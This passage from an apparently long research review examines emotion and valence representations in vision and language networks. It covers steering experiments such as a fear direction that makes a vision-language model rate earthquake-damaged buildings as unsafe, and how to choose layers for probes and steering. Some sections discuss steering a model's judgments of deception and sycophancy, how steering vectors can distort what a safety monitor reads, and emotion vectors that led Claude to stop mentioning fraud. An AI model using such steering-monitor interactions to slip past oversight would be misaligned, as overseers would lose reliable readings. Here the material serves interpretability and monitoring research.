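Removing the same number of random filters had almost no effect. Removing or amplifying selective filters had larger effects in deep layers than in early ones, and amplifying them had a statistically clear advantage over amplifying random filters in the middle and deep layers.

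A change in the network's criterion for answering "unpleasant" could produce much of the impressive contrast with random filters. The filters that respond most to unpleasant pictures presumably provide much of the evidence for that answer. Without them, the network may seldom give it, even if it still ranks the pictures correctly. Suppose a test contains 100 unpleasant pictures and the network now labels only 10 of them unpleasant, with no false alarms. Its F1 score is 0.18, although a lower threshold might restore most of its performance. Amplifying the filters would push the network toward answering "unpleasant". Reporting d′ (sensitivity) and c (criterion) for the new layer's answers would show how much information the lesion had destroyed.

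Even a real loss of information would show only that the new layer used these filters. Liu and colleagues chose filters that distinguished emotions, added an output that had to distinguish emotions, and found that the output depended on those filters. The original VGG-16 had no emotion output and was built to name objects, so testing whether it used the filters would require measuring whether the lesions changed how it named objects.

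### Predictions improve towards the end of the network

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, asked how well such networks could predict people's feelings about pictures. They mainly used OASIS, a collection of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. One group of 822 people had rated the photographs for valence and arousal, and another of 751 for beauty. A second collection, with ratings for beauty only, included artworks, faces, buildings and landscapes. The researchers used regression to predict each picture's average rating from the activations it produced in each layer of 180 networks. They always tested the regression on a picture they had not used to fit it.

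People disagree, so no model can predict the ratings perfectly. The researchers estimated the limit by splitting the raters in half at random and correlating the two halves' average ratings. The score is then

explainable variance explained = r² / r_split²

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings and r_split the correlation between the halves, adjusted for their smaller size. For valence, the average r among 72 networks that had learned to recognise objects was 0.663, and r_split was 0.992. The score is therefore 0.440/0.984, or about 45%. It was 51% for arousal and 57% for beauty, and 53.5% over all the ratings and both collections. The best purely visual network reached 72.9%.

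These networks had never been given emotional labels. Some had learned without any labels, by matching altered versions of the same photograph, and they predicted the ratings just as well. So the predictions don't depend on people having told the network which pictures show weapons or babies, although a network may learn to group such pictures without labels. Training still mattered, since all 72 networks did better than copies with random weights. Among 24 networks that had learned different visual tasks from the same pictures, those trained to recognise objects or scenes predicted the ratings better than those trained on tasks such as finding edges or estimating depth.

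The predictions improved almost steadily from the first layer to the last. On OASIS, the best layer was on average 93% of the way through the network for arousal, 95.5% for valence and 96% for beauty. The correlation rose by about 0.42 from the first layer to the last. Since the best layers averaged about 0.69, the first ones probably reached no more than about 0.3, or 9% of the variance, which is some information about how a picture makes people feel, but not much.

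The confined view predicts a late peak, but a late peak is weak evidence for that view because object recognition peaks late too. If people's feelings about a picture depend mainly on what it shows, any method that predicts those feelings will do best in the layers where the picture's content is easiest to identify. To separate valence from content, researchers would have to compare pictures of the same thing, such as a sleeping dog and a snarling dog, and find the first layer where the network's activations distinguish them.

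### How far simple image statistics go

Early layers respond to properties like edges, texture and colour, which can partly predict how people rate a picture's emotional effect, even without a network. Redies, Grebenkina and colleagues (2020), in *Global Image Properties Predict Ratings of Affective Pictures*, calculated 13 such properties, including average colour, symmetry and edge density, for five collections of emotional pictures. The properties explained between 6 and 20% of the variance in valence and arousal ratings. A more flexible classifier predicted whether a picture's rating was high or low with 58 to 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

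These figures suggest that image statistics alone could explain how well the early layers did in the study by Conwell and colleagues. They also qualify the GIST control that Liu and colleagues ran. Simple image properties do carry some emotional information, even if GIST didn't capture it, though removing colour must have eliminated some of that information.

*SpiderNets* (Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) compiles figures for how well three kinds of predictor account for valence. Global image statistics explain about 20% of the variance. Descriptions that imitate early visual processing, partly by summarising the early layers of a convolutional network, reach a correlation of about 0.47, or 22% of the variance. Features from deep networks reach about 0.88, or 77%. The studies used different pictures and methods, and some of the deep networks had learned from emotional labels. One was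 EmoNet, a version of AlexNet retrained to sort pictures into 20 emotional categories, which it could do reliably for 11 of them, according to Lab Manager's *A Computer That Understands How You Feel*. These differences do not easily explain a gap as wide as that between 22 and 77%.

The middle figure comes from *Direct perception of affective valence from vision* (Sadeghi, Gu and colleagues, 2024), which takes a more favourable view of early valence. A commentary on that work, *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World*, describes valence as a basic visual quality like texture, so that a surface can look unpleasant much as it can look rough. A correlation of 0.47 is large enough to make this worth investigating, but it shows only that simple visual qualities correlate with valence. A brain or network might register those qualities without using them to evaluate anything.

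Redies and colleagues describe an experiment in which pictures' amplitude spectra contained information about valence that people evidently did not rely on when rating the pictures. A picture's amplitude spectrum records the strength of the coarse and fine patterns of light and dark that make it up. A classifier given only the spectra distinguished aversive from neutral pictures 70% of the time. But when the experimenters exchanged the spectra, giving aversive pictures the spectra of neutral ones and the reverse, people's ratings did not change.

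### Words and a valence axis

The most accurate networks in the survey by Conwell and colleagues had learned from text as well as images. OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that learned together to match pictures with their captions. The researchers could explain up to 87% of the explainable variance from the activations of its image encoder. Captions often contain words like "beautiful", so CLIP may have learned people's evaluations directly. It also learned from 400 million pictures, far more than most of the other networks.

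In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the influences of language and vision on ratings of beauty. They compared networks with the same design and 15 million training pictures. Learning from captions alone gave no reliable advantage over learning from pictures alone, but learning from both added about 7 percentage points.

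They also converted CLIP's description of each picture into a written caption and tried to predict beauty from the caption. The original captions, processed with the language model GPT-2, explained 38.6% of the explainable variance, compared with about 85% for the image encoder. Counting the words in the captions explained 19.4%. Better captions and a different language model raised the 38.6% to 59.9%. Much of what predicts beauty was therefore missing from the captions, but a short caption leaves out most of any picture. A page-long description of the light, colours and composition might close more of the gap.

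In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) looked for valence along a single direction in CLIP. He took about 50 pictures for each of nine emotional categories, such as decomposing fruit for disgust, and averaged CLIP's activations for each category. He then found the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Across 11,811 other pictures, position along this direction correlated with people's valence ratings at 0.64. None of 1,000 random directions did better than 0.11, while a model trained on the ratings reached 0.81.

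The axis is more specific than a regression on thousands of features, because Radwan fitted nothing to the ratings. Human judgements still played a part, since emotional categories guided the choice of pictures. The result does not cover early layers, because the activations came from CLIP's second-to-last layer. It also does not show that CLIP uses the axis. Removing valence axes from three language models made them 5 to 37 percentage points worse at classifying sentence sentiment, but Radwan did not repeat this test on the image encoder.

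Valence in CLIP extends beyond pictures of faces, snakes and wounds. In *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP's activations explained 86.5% of the variance in valence and 80.7% in arousal across 1,544 photographs of rooms, shops, shrines and other places without people in them. However, the activations organised valence and arousal differently for these photographs than for OASIS, which suggests that a pleasant room and a pleasant animal don't simply share one "pleasant" feature.

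### Predicting feelings is not having values

None of these networks has to like or dislike anything for the predictions to work. Suppose a network has separate features for snakes, smiles and wounds, each of which measures how much of the thing a picture contains. A regression can then predict people's ratings as

rating ≈ w₁ · snake + w₂ · smile + w₃ · wound

The network supplies the three features, but the weights come from people's ratings of the pictures. If most people dislike snakes, w₁ might be −2 when fitted to their ratings and +2 when fitted to those of a zookeeper who is fond of snakes. The same activations predict both sets of ratings, so neither evaluation can be the network's own. A regression can use any feature that people's feelings depend on, so it can predict more feelings when the network describes a scene in more detail.

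Pegler and colleagues adapted several networks to predict how frightening people with a fear of spiders would find 313 pictures, most of which contained spiders. They then generated 500 images to maximise one network's fear output. A copy of that network trained only to recognise objects classified 83.8% of these images as spiders, so the images that this network rated most frightening were mainly very spider-like ones.

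Conwell and colleagues would accept most of this. They call the networks "affectless" and argue that this makes them useful. They suggest that if a system without feelings can predict most of what people feel, perception may contribute more to human feelings than many theories allow. That is a hypothesis about people, and the predictions also fit another explanation. People might recognise a snake and only then evaluate it in the amygdala, in which case a network that recognised snakes would predict their feelings just as well.

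The objection applies to some possible results more than others. If a network had a general feature for beauty, a regression trained on one kind of picture should work on others. Conwell and colleagues tested this and found that a regression trained on the beauty of landscapes in one collection predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other with a correlation of 0.47. The average for all the categories of OASIS was 0.31, but a regression trained on the beauty of faces averaged only 0.06. The features that predicted a face's beauty in these networks were apparently specific to faces. Radwan's axis is better evidence for a shared direction because it came from pictures of many different things, but CLIP may have learned it from the captions.

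The same objection applies to studies of the human brain. Activity in the visual cortex that appears to track valence may only track what a picture shows, such as a snake. Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues addressed this by asking a new group of people which action would suit each picture, such as retreating from a snarling dog. They reduced the cortex's tuning to 20 dimensions, which explained 40% of the variance in these choices. Twenty dimensions computed directly from the labels for the pictures' content and emotion explained significantly less. The visual cortex therefore seems to emphasise the properties that matter for action. We wouldn't expect this emphasis in a network that merely described its input, so the same comparison could be made for networks.

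### How to show that a network uses valence

An object-recognition network is a poor place to look for values because it doesn't make choices. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in its third layer that separates unpleasant pictures from pleasant ones. Removing that direction would not show that the network evaluates anything. If the network then mistakes snakes for ropes, it was using the direction to recognize snakes. If it still names every object correctly, it either didn't need the direction or had the same information elsewhere.

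The network needs an output of its own for which valence matters, such as an agent's decision whether to approach what it sees, or the response chosen by a vision–language model that also describes the picture. Removing an early valence direction should then change the choice but not how well the network identifies objects, as in the test suggested for refusal. Removing other directions that carry as much visual information should not have this effect. The pictures should match in colour, texture and brightness, and the experimenter should also swap their spectra, because an early layer could otherwise influence the choice through a property that merely accompanies danger in the training pictures.

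That would show that the network uses early evaluative content, but this content might reflect only what is usually dangerous. To find the network's own preferences, one could train two agents from the same starting point, reward one for approaching snakes and the other for avoiding them, and show both the same snake. A feature that means "snake" should respond the same way in both agents, while a feature that reflects their preferences should respond in opposite ways. If these opposite responses appeared in the first layers, training would have put a preference into early vision. Existing experiments don't settle this, because Leem and colleagues froze the visual layers during emotional learning, and in EmoFB affect reaches those layers through feedback that its designers built in.

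## Does steering change what a model perceives or what it decides?

Object-recognition networks don't make choices, but a vision–language model can be asked to judge what it sees. In October 2026, Zhou had the vision–language model Qwen2.5-VL inspect photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Adding a direction for fear to its activations raised the share of unsafe buildings it reported as unsafe from 27.0% to 75.7%. The added direction may have made the damage look worse to the model, or it may only have lowered the amount of damage the model required to call a building unsafe.

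### What a successful edit can show

A steering vector need not have its effect at the layer where a researcher adds it. Each block adds to the residual stream, so a vector v added with strength α at layer l is usually still part of the sum at the last layer L:

h_L = h_l + αv + (whatever blocks l + 1 to L add)

The vector can therefore change the reply by altering what later blocks compute, or by persisting to the output and directly raising the scores of certain words. Neither requires layer l to evaluate anything when the model runs without steering.

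Suppose a vector raises the logit of "unsafe" by 3 relative to "safe". A picture that had a 12% chance of being called unsafe now has a 73% chance, and one that had a 50% chance now has a 95% chance. The logit shifts by the same amount for a ruin and for an undamaged house, so the answers change even though the vector adds no information about either building.

Billa argues that this direct route explains much of when steering works. The study used tasks with one-word answers, such as capitals and opposites, and applied the logit lens at each layer to see whether the right answer already ranked first. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering had no effect in the early layers and worked in the late layers, where the logit lens began to rank the right answers first. For example, a vector for "Paris" at layer 22 made the model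 continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 did nothing. The vector probably just promoted the word "Paris", so this result is little evidence that Gemma works out the location of Big Ben at layer 22. Longer replies may depend less on this route, since their content is not a single word.

A failed edit is just as hard to interpret. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a happiness direction at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes showed that the edit worked at that layer but its effect disappeared a few layers later, which the paper attributes to self-repair. Steering a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output. A null result from one early layer therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use evaluative content there.

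### Controls for a steering experiment

Researchers can steer with random directions of the same length to check whether any disturbance of that size would have a similar effect. If none of n random directions has as large an effect as the chosen one, the p-value is 1/(n + 1), the smallest this comparison can give. With five random directions, that minimum is about 0.17, and researchers need at least 19 to reach 0.05.

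Steering with directions for other emotions, built in the same way, tests which aspect of fear matters. If the happiness direction has the same effect, any emotion may produce it. If the sadness direction has the effect and the happiness direction doesn't, the cause may be unpleasantness in general.

The most informative control is to probe the model between the edit and the output, for example to check whether it still represents a wall as leaning by the same amount. The probe's reading must exclude the vector's own contribution, as with the danger probe discussed earlier. It also helps to add the vector only at the words or image patches that describe the input and read the answer at a later position, because the vector can then affect the answer's score only through attention, not directly.

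### A fear direction and 65 buildings

Zhou tested the model on 65 buildings. Inspectors had labelled 37 of them Red (unsafe), 11 Yellow (restricted use) and 17 Green. The model first wrote a structured report from the photographs, including the severity of six kinds of hazard. A search then added three similar past cases and some inspection rules, and the model used this material to choose a colour.

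The fear direction came from unrelated photographs that people had labelled by emotion. Zhou filtered out pictures of damaged buildings, disasters, construction sites and war, so that the direction would not just detect rubble. This removed 45% of the fear pictures. Zhou then subtracted the model's average activation for neutral scenes from its average for frightening ones, and added half the difference while the model assessed the buildings.

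Steering changed 40 of the 65 verdicts and made 38 of those 40 more severe. Subtracting the direction instead eliminated all Red verdicts. Steering with a happiness direction of the same kind added only one correct Red verdict.

The published rates are enough to work out how many buildings the model called Red in each condition.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings called Red (of 37) | Other buildings called Red (of 28) | d′ | c |
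|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, correct report supplied | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.91 |
| No steering, lower threshold for Red | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Before steering there were no false alarms, and z(0) is infinite. Zhou therefore used a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

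H = (10 + 0.5) / (37 + 1) = 0.276, so z(H) = −0.594

FA = (0 + 0.5) / (28 + 1) = 0.017, so z(FA) = −2.114

d′ = −0.594 + 2.114 = 1.52

c = −½ (−0.594 − 2.114) = 1.35

With the fear direction, the model gave 38 Red verdicts. Since 28 of these were correct, 10 were false alarms:

H = 28.5 / 38 = 0.750, so z(H) = 0.675

FA = 10.5 / 29 = 0.362, so z(FA) = −0.353

d′ = 0.675 + 0.353 = 1.03

c = −½ (0.675 − 0.353) = −0.16

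The criterion c fell by about 1.5 and d′ fell by 0.49. The model became much more inclined to say Red, and its 18 additional hits came with 10 false alarms. When Zhou instead improved what the unsteered model perceived, by giving it the correct report for each building, it gained 13 hits and no false alarms.

The fall in d′ is weak evidence that fear made the model worse at telling buildings apart. The original 1.52 depends heavily on the 0.5 added to a false-alarm count of zero. A true false-alarm rate of 5% would give a d′ of only 1.03, yet a sample of 28 buildings would still contain no false alarms about 24% of the time. d′ is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. With the random direction, two extra hits and two false alarms lowered it by 0.60.

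The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. For that row, Zhou left the activations alone and lowered the probability threshold for a Red verdict until there were again 38. The evidence was unchanged, yet d′ fell by 1. This can happen when the evidence varies more for one group than for the other, as Cacioli found with factual questions. Steering got three more buildings right in each group than the lower threshold did, which Zhou counts as an advantage of steering, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The criterion clearly moved, but there is no good evidence that discrimination improved.

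The controls are less convincing than the main result. Zhou tried only one random direction at the strength used for that result. Five more at twice that strength all had much smaller effects than the fear direction, but with only five, the p-value cannot be below 0.17. The sadness direction was not a usable control, because adding it made the model label nearly every emotional picture "sadness". The effect may therefore come from unpleasantness in general rather than from fear.

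### The "perception" stage is not an early layer

The shift in c could still mean that every building looked more damaged to the model, so Zhou tried to separate the possibilities by steering one step at a time. Steering only the first step, which Zhou calls perception, produced 17 of the 18 additional hits. Steering only the second step, with the report and retrieved material held fixed, produced one.

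The perception stage is the first step of a two-step pipeline, rather than an early part of the network. In that step the whole model runs repeatedly to write a report of up to 1,024 tokens. In both steps Zhou added the vector at layers 22 to 24 of the language model's 28, so the vision encoder and the layers below 22 processed the photographs exactly as they had without steering. The vector could influence those lower layers only through the words of the report, once the model had written them. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that fear changed what the model saw, or that evaluation enters early.

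*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of another vision–language model, found that steering at the image positions worked better in earlier layers, and suggests that this is because late layers no longer use those positions. If Qwen2.5-VL works similarly, the vector added at layer 22 may have acted mainly on the text the model was writing, with little effect through the pictures.

Writing "severe" in a report is itself a response, and language models can also invent perceptual details to suit an answer. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude "How does he feel?" without providing a picture or saying who "he" was, and steered the opening words of its reply. With the "angry" vector, Claude said he felt angry and described clenched fists and bared teeth. Without steering, it said he felt defeated and described a slumped posture. Claude couldn't have seen any of these details, so a model's description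 of damage is weak evidence that it has perceived any.

The average total severity in the earthquake reports rose both when Zhou added the fear direction (from 5.02 to 6.57) and when Zhou subtracted it (from 5.31 to 6.60), although the final verdicts moved the other way when it was subtracted. This doesn't fit a simple account in which fear makes damage look worse. Across the 47 buildings whose reports could be compared, changes in severity correlated with changes in the verdict at only 0.31. Agreement on the type of construction, which should not depend on fear, fell to 27 of 65 buildings.

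The vector had almost no effect in the second step, where the model chose the colour. This rules out the explanation that it simply raised the score of the word "Red", because it should then have worked best in that step. It must have changed the verdicts mostly through the report, whether through the severity ratings, the rest of the wording, or the search, since a different report can retrieve different past cases. To isolate the effect of the ratings, a researcher could insert only the steered severity ratings into the original reports and keep the retrieved cases fixed. Probes for a leaning wall or a collapsed roof, applied before the model writes anything, would test whether its representation of the building had changed.

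### Does Claude still understand what it is choosing?

An appendix to the study by Sofroniew and colleagues compares three steering strengths, given as fractions of the activations' usual size. With strong "blissful" steering, Claude stopped mentioning fraud when asked about defrauding elderly people, so emotion vectors can change what Claude understands an activity to be.

At a steering strength of 0.1, the "blissful" vector changed little. Claude still refused to help defraud elderly people, and offered to discuss how to protect them from scams. With the "hostile" vector at 0.3, Claude wrote that anyone who explains science in simple terms is "exposing your own ignorance and insecurity". Claude understood this harmless activity correctly but judged it differently. At 0.5, the reply was a tirade against someone who thinks they can "waltz in here", and it didn't mention science.

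The researchers conclude that moderate steering changes the emotional perspective from which the model views the task, while strong steering may confuse the model or degrade its perception of the input. Preferences measured at a steering strength of 0.3, rather than the 0.5 used in the main experiment, would be better evidence that the vectors change how Claude evaluates an option, because its descriptions at 0.3 still name the right activity. The descriptions are only a partial test, though, because Claude could name an activity correctly and still misrepresent a detail, such as who would be harmed.

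In another experiment in the appendix, the steered model was asked "What just happened?" It usually replied that the conversation had only begun, sometimes in a tone that matched the emotion. It did not recount events from the stories used to build the vectors, which makes it less likely that the vectors work by inserting false facts, at least when the prompt describes no situation.

In the appendix, the researchers also suggest why these vectors changed preferences strongly only in the middle layers. Attention heads there may choose between the options by reading the emotion represented on each option's words, so a vector added after those heads would come too late to affect the choice. This doesn't explain why early steering fails, since a vector added early could persist until the middle layers, unless later blocks cancel it, as in *Stories in Space*.

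### Judging a conversation and writing a reply

Bajwa and Poesio measured separately how steering changes a model's judgments about a conversation and how it changes the model's own replies. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and whether a situation is high-stakes. To test its judgments, they asked it a yes-or-no question about a conversation for each property, such as whether the assistant in it was deceptive. They applied the steering vector only to the words of the conversation, so it did not act directly at the position where the model answered. To test its replies, they steered the model as it wrote, and another language model rated each reply from 1 to 10.

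They expressed the first effect as

effect = (steered − unsteered) / (positive − unsteered)

Each term is the average of P(yes) − P(no). "Unsteered" refers to conversations without the property, "steered" to the same conversations after steering, and "positive" to conversations that really have the property. A value of 1 means steering moved the answers all the way from the unsteered average to the positive average.

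On real low-stakes conversations, the strongest steering had an effect of 1.34, meaning it moved the model's answers further than a real high-stakes conversation would have. Yet the rating of the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On examples similar to the training data, that rating rose more, from 4.08 to 7.54. Steering can therefore change how a model judges a situation much more than how it responds, but whether it does depends on the data.

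Sycophancy showed the opposite mismatch. On arithmetic questions, one steering setting made the model less likely to call an honest reply sycophantic, but raised the sycophancy rating of its own replies from about 1 to 9.42. The replies' coherence also fell to 4.17 out of 10, which may partly explain the high rating.

Bajwa and Poesio call the yes-or-no measure the model's perception of the conversation. It is closer to perception than the replies are, but it is still an answer to a question. A model might represent the stakes correctly but have a lower threshold for saying yes. Adding conversations that really are high-stakes to the steered set would make it possible to calculate d′ and c.

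### The best layers for reading and for steering

Researchers often steer a model at the layer where a probe works best. Two studies from 2026 compared the best layers for probing with the best layers for steering. Bajwa and Poesio selected the best single layer for a probe and the best block of five layers for changing the model's yes-or-no answers. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues studied emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotion and measured steering by the emotional tone of the text the models wrote.

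| Model | Property | Best layer for reading | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers) | Emotion | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) | Emotion | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers) | Emotion | 10 | 19 |

In four of the six rows, steering worked best at a layer well before the one where the property was easiest to read, as it did for preferences in Gemma. This is reasonable, since a vector can affect the reply only if enough layers remain to act on it, while a probe can use everything the network has already computed.

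But the exact gaps deserve little weight. The deception probe was almost perfect from layer 11 to layer 20, so its best layer is close to arbitrary. In MiniCPM-o, steering four layers at once towards joy had no reliable effect, so the model's best steering layer is doubtful too. Bajwa and Poesio's best blocks all lie earlier than the band from 48 to 74% of a network's depth that Wang and colleagues describe as an invariant of steering.

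The headline figure of *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* is also inflated. Wang and colleagues report that steering Qwen2.5-Omni in the middle and late layers was about 26 times as effective as steering it at layer 27, where the probe worked best, but this compares steering four layers with steering one. On a scale where 1 would be a change from no joy to complete joy, steering the four layers together raised joy by 0.549, and steering layer 27 alone raised it by 0.021. Steering layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152, about 7 times the effect at layer 27. Even this ratio means little, because the effect at layer 27 was indistinguishable from zero and the interval for layer 18 just included zero. A larger sweep of single layers is more convincing. Across all 28 layers and 16,800 generated texts, the effects for joy, anger and sadness peaked at layers 18, 17 and 20 respectively and were close to zero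 at both ends of the network.

Wang and colleagues think steering fails at layer 27 because the model's output is already settled by then. With the logit lens, they found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23. Billa's late-layer successes show that this isn't a general rule. A vector for "Paris" added near the output can change a one-word answer because it points towards that word. A vector that separates joyful inputs from neutral ones may not point towards any particular word, in which case later layers would have to turn it into joyful text.

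### Choosing layers to monitor and to steer

A developer should use separate tests to choose which layers to read for detection and which to steer. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) follows this principle in a small model. Its method reads layers 6, 10 and 18 for detection and steers only at layer 10, but the paper does not establish that these are the best choices.

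The test for choosing a monitor's layer should use conversations unlike the training data. On real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's best probe for detecting high stakes ranked a high-stakes example above a low-stakes one 77% of the time, compared with 99% on examples similar to its training data. A layer chosen using only similar examples may not work best in practice.

A test of steering should measure the replies themselves and check that they remain coherent and that the model still describes its input correctly. It should also cover the positions the developer intends to steer, since *Line of Sight* suggests that the best layer may be earlier for image patches than for text.

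The choice of steering layers also affects monitoring. Steering doesn't change what a monitor below the steered layers reads, as long as the text is the same, but a monitor above them may pick up the steering vector along with the input. For sycophancy in Llama, the best steering layers are 6 to 10 and the best reading layer is 19, so a developer who used both would have to recalibrate the monitor on steered runs. A second monitor below layer 6 would not need recalibration, but it might miss sycophancy that the model represents only in later layers.

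If an earthquake service only wants to miss fewer unsafe buildings, it can lower the probability threshold for calling a building unsafe instead of steering the model. In Zhou's test, this found 25 of the 37 unsafe buildings, three fewer than steering did, and gave three more false alarms. But it left the written reports unchanged, so an inspector would not have to wonder whether the fear direction had altered the description of the walls.
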